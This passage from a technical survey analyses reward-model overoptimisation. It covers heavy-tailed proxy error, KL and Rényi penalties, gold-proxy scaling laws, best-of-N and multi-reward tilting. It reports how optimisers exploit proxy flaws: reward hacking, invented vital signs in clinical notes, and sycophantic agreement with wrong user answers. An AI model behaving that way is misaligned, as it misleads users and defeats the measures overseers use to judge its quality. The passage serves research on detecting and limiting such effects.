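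This is good evidence against heavy tails within the range sampled. But 16,000 texts give little information about scores rarer than one in 16,000, and strong optimisation can make much rarer outputs common. The search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences. $U$ could also be light-tailed even though the error is heavy-tailed, if true value offsets the error, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

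Newer work also mostly finds light reward tails on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail closely follows a truncated normal distribution across various prompts and models, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. Zhang and colleagues note that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

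They found heavier tails when they trained a policy to exploit an eight-billion-parameter reward model by passing it raw token codes, which need not form meaningful text. With a KL penalty, the exponential averages of the resulting rewards grew faster than those of a normal distribution. This doesn't establish a heavy tail under the base model, which is what the theorems concern, because an exponential tail would have the same effect and the rewards came from the attacking policy. The experiment does show that a sample of ordinary text can miss very high scores that an optimiser finds.

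Estimates of tail thickness are also fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores instead of rewards. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change the tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The scores seemed to have very heavy tails when expressed as probabilities, but light tails when converted to log-odds.

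Tilting uses the size of the reward, so the choice of scale matters. Best-of-N and hard conditioning on a fixed top share of outputs use only the ranking, so squashing the reward without changing the order does not affect their results. Squashing can make the tilted policy exist, but it cannot correct a reward model that ranks errors highest.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. For rewards scaled from 0 to 1, it calls the tail heavy when many outputs score close to the maximum. Its per-prompt estimates are therefore not evidence of rare, enormous scores.

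### Bounded rewards

Real rewards are bounded, but they can still behave like heavy-tailed ones over the range that optimisation reaches. Suppose we cap the power-law reward at 1,000, and outputs at the cap have base probability $10^{-9}$. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises mean reward by 10 units with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the base model. If the reward were normal with the same variance, the same gain would require 67 nats.

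The cap restores the tilted policy and makes the gain vanish as the KL divergence tends to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the gain is at most $999\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. But this still allows a gain of 22 at a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, so the guarantee has little practical value. The practical effect depends on whether the KL divergence needed per unit of score, $-\log(p_t)/t$, falls over the range of scores that optimisation can reach.

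### The Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ tends to 1 and never decreases as $\alpha$ grows. Because it averages a power of the probability ratio, it is large when a policy makes a very rare output much more common. Across the four policies in the power-law table, the order-2 divergence rises from 8.4 to 10.7, 13.0 and 15.3 nats as the KL divergence falls toward zero.

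Under a Rényi budget of order $\alpha$, the best policy multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to $(U-b)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. Outputs scoring below the threshold $b$ get zero probability, and the weight of the others grows as a power of the reward rather than exponentially. This policy exists when $|U|^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ has a finite mean, which for $\alpha = 2$ means that $U$ has finite variance.

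For order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in proxy reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]\le\sigma_U\sqrt{e^{D_2(\pi\|\pi_0)}-1},$$

where $\sigma_U$ is the base standard deviation. In the power-law example, a gain of 10 therefore needs at least 4.9 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for every order above 1 when the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. Their bound grows like $D_\alpha^{1/\theta}$. It covers heavy tails with $\theta<1$ but not power laws, and it does not shrink to zero with the divergence.

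These results limit how much proxy reward a policy can gain, but they do not guarantee any gain in true value. If the order-2 budget is small enough that the best policy keeps every output, the change in true value is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(V,U)}{\sigma_U}\sqrt{e^{D_2(\pi\|\pi_0)}-1}.$$

If the covariance is negative, true value falls under the Rényi penalty too.

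Zhang and colleagues made a proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to powers of up to 10. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. They used the same penalty coefficient throughout, but a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. The stronger reward model only approximates true value.

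Limiting Rényi divergence does not guarantee that true value will improve when reward-model error has a heavy tail, as best-of-$N$ shows. Best-of-$N$ multiplies no output's probability by more than $N$, so its Rényi divergence of every order is at most $\log N$. Kwa and colleagues simulated it with independent error and true value, giving true value twice the standard deviation of the error wherever the error's variance was finite. With normal error, true value kept rising up to $N=65{,}536$. With lognormal or Student-t error, it usually peaked at an $N$ between 100 and 1,000 and then declined. With Lévy error, which has an extremely heavy tail, it never rose clearly above its starting level.

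## Does measured quality rise and then fall under optimisation?

Several experiments have found that measured quality rises and then falls as optimisation against a reward model gets stronger, even though the reward model's score keeps rising. The turning point depends largely on how well the reward model ranks the outputs it scores highest. Nearly all of these experiments, however, use another model to measure quality.

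### Gold and proxy reward models

The founding experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

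Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$, and measure the gold score from its base-model average. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with separate coefficients for each method. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ is the tilt strength here.) Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
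|---|---|---|
| Gold score peaks at $d=$ | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Height of the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score is back at its base level at | 4 times the peak's KL | about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum best-of-N score, but that is the location of the peak, not its height.

The KL divergence at which quality peaks varies. As the proxy gets larger, $b$ falls smoothly for both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fits all proxy sizes, so a larger proxy moves the peak to a higher KL divergence. The size of the policy matters less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

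Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot be right for very weak optimisation.

Neither formula can hold for all $d$ if gold scores are normally distributed under the base model with standard deviation $\sigma$. The Donsker–Varadhan bound, applied to minus the gold score, implies that no policy can lower the mean gold score by more than $\sqrt2\,\sigma d$. The best-of-N formula eventually falls like $bd^2$, so it must fail once $d$ exceeds $(a+\sqrt2\,\sigma)/b$. Gao and colleagues' remark that the second term implies an unbounded loss therefore applies to the fitted curve, but not necessarily to the policy.

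They also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty stopped the policy at a smaller KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The result doesn't contradict the theory of tilting, which guarantees nothing about true value.

### What a peak rules out

In the earlier case of independent Gaussian value and error, the tilted policy's mean true value is

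$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}}\;d,$$

a straight line in $d$ that never turns down. Gao and colleagues make the same point with the average gold score at a given proxy score, which in this case rises in a straight line.

Their best-of-N results rule out more than Gaussian error. Let $q$ be an output's proxy score expressed as a quantile of the base model's scores, and let $\bar m(q)$ be the average true value at that quantile. Best-of-N then has mean true value

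$$\int_0^1 \bar m(q)\,N q^{N-1}\,dq.$$

Increasing $N$ moves weight towards higher quantiles, so, as with tilting, quality can fall only if $\bar m$ decreases somewhere. No such decrease occurs if the error is independent of the true value $V$ and has a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave), whatever the distribution of $V$. Normal and exponential densities are both log-concave.

With independent error of this kind, an upper limit on true value only makes the curve level off, as in the earlier example of correct and wrong answers. For the curve to fall, the error must either depend on true value or have a heavier tail. The two are dependent, for example, when a separate group of exploits has high scores and low value. Simulations by Kwa and colleagues showed that heavy-tailed error can make the curve fall under best-of-N, but the reward models they measured mostly looked light-tailed.

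Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that value and error are dependent. They suggest that optimisation moves outputs away from the reward model's training data, which makes its scores less reliable. They attribute the curve's linear term to ordinary noise in the proxy and its declining term to this loss of reliability. The curves alone cannot confirm this division, because dependent Gaussian value and error also give a straight line, with a different slope.

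### The effect of more preference data

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design on a larger scale to find out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts they drew 8,192 responses, then applied best-of-N and exponential tilting to that pool.

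The highest gold gain grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On this fit, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 9% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. The exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit about equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance, but the larger proxies favoured the square root. Since $N$ stopped at 8,192, a proxy whose gold score was still rising there would have a higher peak than the one recorded.

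Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a model in which each response has an independent normal gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the KL budget is $K$ and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than the best of roughly $2pM$ normal draws. The paper therefore recommends a KL budget that grows like $\log(pM)$.

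This argument explains why gains run out but not why quality falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the best estimate of gold reward given the comparisons. Mean gold reward then equals mean proxy reward under every policy, so a larger budget cannot reduce it. Quality can fall only if the proxy overrates some responses relative to that estimate.

### Can there be more than one peak?

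If quality had only one peak, a developer could increase $N$ until quality began to fall and then stop. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim in a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-N and similar methods, mean true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or changes direction exactly once. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline.

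The theorem as stated covers every bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose outputs have true value 1 if their proxy scores lie between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or above the 99.999th, and 0 otherwise. Mean true value under best-of-N is then 0.10 at $N=1$, 0.95 at $N=40$, 0.10 at $N=10{,}000$ and almost 1 at $N=1{,}000{,}000$, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds for best-of-N and tilting if $\bar m$ itself changes direction at most once. This is an assumption about the reward model, and it is plausible for one with a single main flaw.

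Differentiating the integral for best-of-N with respect to $N$, treated as continuous, gives the covariance of true value with $\log q$ among the selected outputs. Quality peaks, and optimisation should stop, where this covariance changes from positive to negative. The condition for tilting is the same, with $U$ in place of $\log q$. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the best setting using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards. The sample has to reach far enough into the tail. At $N=1{,}000$ the winner usually comes from the top few tenths of a percent of proxy scores, and a few hundred labelled base-model outputs would contain hardly any such outputs.

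The same paper proposes best-of-Poisson, a substitute for tilting that needs little computation. It draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of candidates and keeps the best. When proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilt's at the same mean reward. For any other reward distribution, best-of-Poisson amounts to tilting by an output's rank rather than its raw score.

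### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much harm an error does at different points on the scale. They assume that true value is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model, and that the proxy is an exact function of true value and is also uniform. The proxy can therefore put outputs in the wrong order, but the distribution of scores stays the same, and so does the KL divergence at each tilt strength. If $m(u)$ is the true value of outputs with proxy score $u$, the tilted mean is

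$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V]=\frac{\beta}{e^\beta-1}\int_0^1 m(u)\,e^{\beta u}\,du.$$

The exponential weight makes errors near $u=1$ matter most. The table applies the formula to four proxies, the last of which ranks the top tenth of outputs correctly and the other nine tenths in reverse order. The base model's mean true value is 0.5.

| β | KL (nats) | All correct | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed | Only top tenth correct |
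|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Reversing the bottom half barely lowers quality except at weak tilts. Reversing the top half makes quality rise and then fall, with a peak near $\beta=4.6$. The paper concludes that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough to guide training, and the last column supports this for strong tilts. But at weak tilts, the same proxy makes outputs worse than the base model's.

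The paper's experiments use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences within pairs of strong responses. The trained policy started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of the stronger Qwen3-8B. On medical prompts, the policy trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons. Refining the rubrics raised this to 22.4% with one pair of good responses, 26.5% with one pair of excellent responses and 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent responses.

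The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one excellent pair, since the number of pairs is the same. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so some of the gain could come from its own preferences. Scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the four varied pairs.

### Smoothing the choice when the proxy is poor

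Soft best-of-N doesn't always pick the highest-scoring candidate, so it relies less on the top score than ordinary best-of-N does. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. They had a one-billion-parameter language model answer prompts from Attaq, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, and used either a strong or a weak reward model to select among up to 256 candidates. GPT-4o then rated how harmless the chosen answers were.

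With the strong reward model, harmlessness ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85 on a normalised scale. With the weak one, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large $N$, and smoothing reduced the decline. The effect was small, since all scores with the weak model lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. The published instructions to GPT-4o are also inconsistent, because they define ratings of 0, 1 and 2 but ask for an answer of 1, 2 or 3.

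Aminian and colleagues support the experiment with upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible true reward. For best-of-N the bound depends on the proxy's largest error, and for soft best-of-N on an exponential average of squared errors, which can be much smaller. In their example with 256 candidates, the bound is about 9.3 for best-of-N and about 5.2 for soft best-of-N with a 5% error rate and the best $\beta$. Rewards there run from 0 to 1, so the true shortfall cannot exceed 1, and we cannot tell from these bounds which method is better.

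### Training on a flawed judge

In two experiments, Dandapanthula and colleagues tested their method of choosing which outputs to label. In the first, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A second model, the proxy, scored the notes for completeness. It gave higher scores to notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, even when the first model had invented them. Another model revised the proxy's scoring rubric using eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the first model on the revised scores.

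When the eight notes came from the base model, training increased the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. Completeness rose, but quality as judged by GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the notes came from the distribution that Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658. Over three training seeds, the quality difference between the two methods was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150).

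The second experiment needs no gold model, because it uses trivia questions with known answers. The user states a wrong answer, and the model must choose between that answer and the correct one. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time. An exact tilt at $\beta=4$ towards a judge that favoured agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on base-model answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but 256 labels on answers from the recommended distribution reduced it to 2.1%. This is direct evidence that tilting can amplify a rare error, although choosing between two answers is far simpler than writing free text.

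### What a gold model leaves out

A gold reward model is itself a proxy. Write its score as $G=V+Y$, where $Y$ is its own error. The difference between proxy and gold score is then $X-Y$, a disagreement between two models, and any mistake they share disappears from it. Under tilting, measured quality changes at the rate

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(G,U)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(V,U)+\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(Y,U).$$

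If the proxy and gold models both overrate long answers, for instance, the last term may be positive, and measured quality can keep rising after true quality has started to fall. Shared mistakes are likely when the proxy learns from the gold model's labels. The last term can also be negative, and measured quality may then peak before true quality does.

One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows the problem. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of $-0.34$. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

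Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture the gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the results may not transfer to real settings, because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

None of the experiments described here directly estimates the joint distribution of true value and error among high-scoring outputs. Aouad and colleagues come closest, with about a million test responses scored by both gold and proxy models, but they report the mean gold reward of optimised policies, not the average gold score at each proxy score. They also plot gold scores alone for four prompts, and in all four distributions the lower tail is longer than the upper. A best-of-N curve gives indirect information, since at each $N$ it averages $\bar m$ over roughly the top $1/N$ of proxy scores, but this averaging obscures any narrow range of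 scores in which exploits are common.

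## What happens when several rewards are constrained at once?

If we keep only the batches that reach targets for several average rewards, their outputs behave in the limit of large batches like draws from a policy tilted by all the rewards, with a separate tilt strength for each. A second reward model can therefore help reveal errors in the first, but only errors the two do not share.

### One multiplier per reward

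Give each output $k$ scores, $U_1,\dots,U_k$, for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and brevity, and write $\mathbf U$ for the list. Draw $n$ outputs independently from the base model and keep the batch only if its average scores fall in a small window around a target list $\mathbf a$. Cramér's theorem has the same form as before, with a list of multipliers $\boldsymbol\beta=(\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k)$ in place of a single number:

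$$I(\mathbf a)=\sup_{\boldsymbol\beta}\{\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\mathbf a-\Lambda(\boldsymbol\beta)\},\qquad \Lambda(\boldsymbol\beta)=\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta_1U_1+\dots+\beta_kU_k}\right].$$

The tilted policy is now

$$\pi_{\boldsymbol\beta}(y)=\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta_1U_1(y)+\dots+\beta_kU_k(y)-\Lambda(\boldsymbol\beta)}.$$

Suppose that some choice of multipliers gives this policy the means $\mathbf a$. Every other policy $\pi$ with the same means then satisfies

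$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\boldsymbol\beta})+\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\mathbf a-\Lambda(\boldsymbol\beta).$$

The last two terms are the same for all these policies, so $\pi_{\boldsymbol\beta}$ has the lowest KL divergence from the base model among them. It is therefore the I-projection, and by the Gibbs conditioning principle it is the limiting distribution of an output in a surviving batch.

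To find the multipliers, minimise the dual function $F(\boldsymbol\beta)=\Lambda(\boldsymbol\beta)-\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\mathbf a$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\beta_i}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\boldsymbol\beta}}[U_i]-a_i,\qquad \frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\beta_i\,\partial\beta_j}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\boldsymbol\beta}}(U_i,U_j).$$

The gradient of $F$ is the difference between the current mean rewards and their targets. Its matrix of second derivatives is a covariance matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so $F$ is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The off-diagonal covariances show how raising one multiplier changes the means of the other rewards. If helpfulness and length are positively correlated, for example, raising the multiplier on helpfulness also makes the outputs longer on average.

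Language modellers were using this construction in the 1990s, long before reward training. In *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models*, Lafferty and Suhm fitted a model of telephone conversations with one multiplier for each word frequency it had to reproduce. They started from a uniform distribution over words, where minimising KL divergence is the same as maximising entropy. The classical fitting method applies when the scores are non-negative and always sum to the same number $M$. Each step adds $\frac1M\log(a_i/\mathbb{E}[U_i])$ to multiplier $i$, so a multiplier rises when its score's current mean is below the target $a_i$.

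### When a solution exists

With finitely many outputs, the mean rewards that policies can reach are the weighted averages of the outputs' reward vectors, and these averages form a convex region. A tilted policy with finite multipliers can reach any target strictly inside this region, and no policy can reach a target outside it. A target on the boundary still has a closest policy, but that policy gives some outputs zero probability, so tilted policies only approach it as some multipliers go to infinity. With unbounded rewards, heavy tails can also prevent a solution, as they do for one reward.

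The closest policy is always unique. The multipliers are also unique unless some weighted sum of the scores is the same for every output, which makes the covariance matrix singular. For example, if $U_1+U_2=1$ for every output, adding the same amount to both multipliers doesn't change the policy.

### Constraints that already hold

Developers usually want each average to be at least $a_i$, not exactly $a_i$. The multipliers must then be zero or positive, and any policy that reaches all the minimums satisfies

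$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\boldsymbol\beta})+\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\mathbf a-\Lambda(\boldsymbol\beta).$$

The tilted policy is optimal if its mean rewards all reach their minimums and the multiplier $\beta_i$ is zero for every reward whose mean exceeds its minimum. When a mean is above its minimum, $\partial F/\partial\beta_i$ is positive, so lowering $\beta_i$ lowers $F$. We can keep lowering $\beta_i$ until the mean falls to the minimum or $\beta_i$ reaches zero. If $\beta_i$ reaches zero first, the constraint is inactive, and nearly every large batch that reaches the other minimums reaches this one too.

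Suppose we also score each response in the four-response example with $U_2$, which is 1 if the response cites a real source and 0 otherwise. Only B and C cite one, so the base model's mean $U_2$ is 0.45. We require the mean of the original proxy, $U_1$, to be at least 1.763 and the mean of $U_2$ to be at least 0.5. The first constraint alone gives the tilt at $\beta_1=1$, which raises the mean of $U_2$ to 0.561. The second constraint is therefore inactive, even though the base model violates it.

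| Requirement on mean $U_2$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 0.531 | 0.88 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.26 | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.539 | 0.79 |
| At least 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.085 | 0.283 | 0.417 | 0.215 | 0.574 | 1.12 |

The last column assumes that D is the fabrication. An exact target of 0.5 gives $U_2$ a negative multiplier, which removes well-sourced answers and makes the fabrication more common. A minimum of 0.7 makes both constraints active, requires another 0.04 nats, and raises the mean true value by about a quarter.

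The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive for sycophancy is a multiplier of this kind. They start from the tilted policy and look for the closest policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model does. In the earlier numerical example, the constraint is active at $\beta=1$, where the penalty brings agreement back to its base rate, and inactive at $\beta=3$. They warn that any practical detector of agreement is noisy, and that optimising against it may exploit its errors.

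### Controlling the distribution of text

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied this method to GPT-2. Its constraints can be pointwise, applying to every output (for example, each text must be about sports), or distributional, applying to the whole collection (for example, half the texts must mention a woman). A pointwise constraint puts the target on the boundary, where the closest policy is the base model conditioned on the output passing.

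Their method has two stages:

1. They sample texts from the base model, weight each text by $e^{\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\mathbf U}$ to estimate the tilted means, and adjust the multipliers to reduce the squared gap from the targets.
2. They train a second model $\pi$ to imitate the resulting distribution by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\boldsymbol\beta}\|\pi)$. The training texts come from a sampling model, which they replace whenever the trained model gets closer to the target.

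A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. Training it toward a target of 50% raised this to about 36%. The exact tilt would multiply the odds of a woman's biography by 12.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.65 nats from the original model. Khalifa and colleagues stopped the first stage once the squared gap was below 0.01, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points. Apart from sampling error, the rest of the shortfall must come from the second stage.

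They also jointly targeted 40% each for science and art and 10% each for business and sports. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 32%, while sports fell from 19.5% to 12% and business stayed near 10%. The targets add up to 100%, so if no biography counted towards two professions, meeting them would require eliminating all other professions, which made up more than half of the base model's biographies. The target would then be on the boundary, and no finite multipliers could reach it.

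In 17 tests with pointwise constraints, KL-penalised reinforcement learning satisfied the constraints slightly more often than their method but produced less varied text. When the goal was very positive text, a single sentence made up 44% of the reinforcement-learning model's 10,000 samples. An ideal tilt with a pass-or-fail reward cannot change a sentence's share of the passing outputs, so the repetition came from training unless that sentence already made up a similar share of the base model's passing outputs.

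### Base-model probability as a second reward

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* uses the base model's own log-probability as a second reward. With multiplier $\alpha-1$ on $\log\pi_0(y)$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta U(y)}.$$

Papagiannis and colleagues derived this law for whole outputs. Its temperature is $1/\alpha$, so values of $\alpha$ above 1 favour text that is probable under the base model.

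Unlike tilting by a single proxy, this can change the odds between two outputs with the same score. When $\alpha>1$, the odds shift toward the more probable output, which helps if errors are rarer than good answers with similar scores. On the four-response prompt, $\alpha=2$ with $\beta\approx1.79$ keeps the mean proxy reward at 1.763 but lowers D's share from 29% to 25%. If D is the fabrication, mean true value rises from 0.88 to 1.01. The same setting would suppress the best answers on a task where they are unusual.

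The paper tested the idea on multiple-choice science questions with images. It combined a seven-billion-parameter model with an artificial proxy of adjustable accuracy, and fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on 200 questions with known answers. When the proxy was very accurate, the fitted $\alpha$ was close to zero. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, the fitted $\beta$ became negative because the proxy's top-ranked answer was probably wrong. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and $\beta$ not allowed to be negative, $\beta$ went to zero, as the multiplier of an inactive constraint does.

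A second experiment combined four small language models on school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 candidate solutions, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. Choosing the candidate with the highest combined score under the fitted weights raised the accuracy of the weakest generator, Gemma-3-1B, from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the strongest best-of-N baseline. But most of the fitted weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, which solves 81.5% of the problems by itself, so much of the gain may come from having a stronger judge. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the candidates, the fitted weights did no better than the best baseline.

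### Do several proxies separate value from error?

Suppose we have $k$ reward models with scores $U_i=V+X_i$, where $V$ and all the errors are independent and normal. Let $V$ have variance $\sigma_V^2$ and each error variance $\sigma_X^2$. If we require the same gain in every score, the multipliers are equal by symmetry. Write each as $\beta/k$, so that the exponent is

$$\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^kU_i=\beta V+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^kX_i.$$

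True value is tilted with strength $\beta$, but each error only with strength $\beta/k$. The mean of $V$ therefore rises by $\beta\sigma_V^2$ and the mean of each error by $\beta\sigma_X^2/k$. The share of the proxy gain that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2/k}=\frac{k}{k+1}\quad\text{when }\sigma_V=\sigma_X.$$

When true value and each proxy's independent error have equal variance, one proxy explains half of the variance in true value, four explain 80% and nine explain 90%. If both variances are 1 and the KL budget is 10 nats, mean true value rises by 3.16 with one proxy and by 4.00 with four, compared with 4.47 if true value were optimised directly.

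An additional proxy helps only if its constraint is active. With both variances equal to 1, requiring a gain of 2 in $U_1$ raises $V$ by 1, which raises $U_2$ by 1 as well. Also requiring a gain of 1 in $U_2$ therefore changes nothing. Requiring a gain of 2 in both scores raises $V$ by 4/3.

The weaker tilt on each error also helps with some other distributions. In the earlier example of exponential error, mean true value had a ceiling of 1. With $k$ independent such errors, the tilt exists for every $\beta<k$, so the ceiling rises to $k$. With power-law errors, the tilted policy still does not exist after averaging, because one enormous error still dominates the average.

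### The ceiling from shared errors

Reward models often learn from the same data and start from similar language models, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho\ge0$, the variance of the average error is $\sigma_X^2[\rho+(1-\rho)/k]$. The real share becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2\left[\rho+(1-\rho)/k\right]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\rho\,\sigma_X^2}\qquad(k\to\infty).$$

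The table gives the real share when the variances of true value and error are equal.

| Error correlation | 1 proxy | 2 | 4 | 16 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 62% | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 57% | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 51% | 52% | 52% | 53% |

With a correlation of 0.25 between proxies, an unlimited number of them is only as good as four independent ones. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* finds a similar ceiling for questions with two possible answers. In its Gaussian model, if each expert alone is right 84% of the time, four independent experts together are right 97.7% of the time, but experts with a correlation of 0.5 never exceed 92.1%, however many are combined.

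We cannot tell how high the ceiling is from the proxy scores alone. Suppose $V$ has variance 1 and the errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Every score then has variance 2, and every pair has covariance 1.5. A true value of variance 1.5 with independent errors of variance 0.5 gives the same variances and covariances. In the first case at most two thirds of the gain is real, while in the second the share approaches 100% as we add proxies. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside measurement of true value. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges, whose disagreement reveals their individual errors but not an error they all share.

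A held-out reward model therefore overestimates the real improvement. In the first case, optimising against one proxy raises a second proxy by 75% as much, although only 50% of the first proxy's gain is real.

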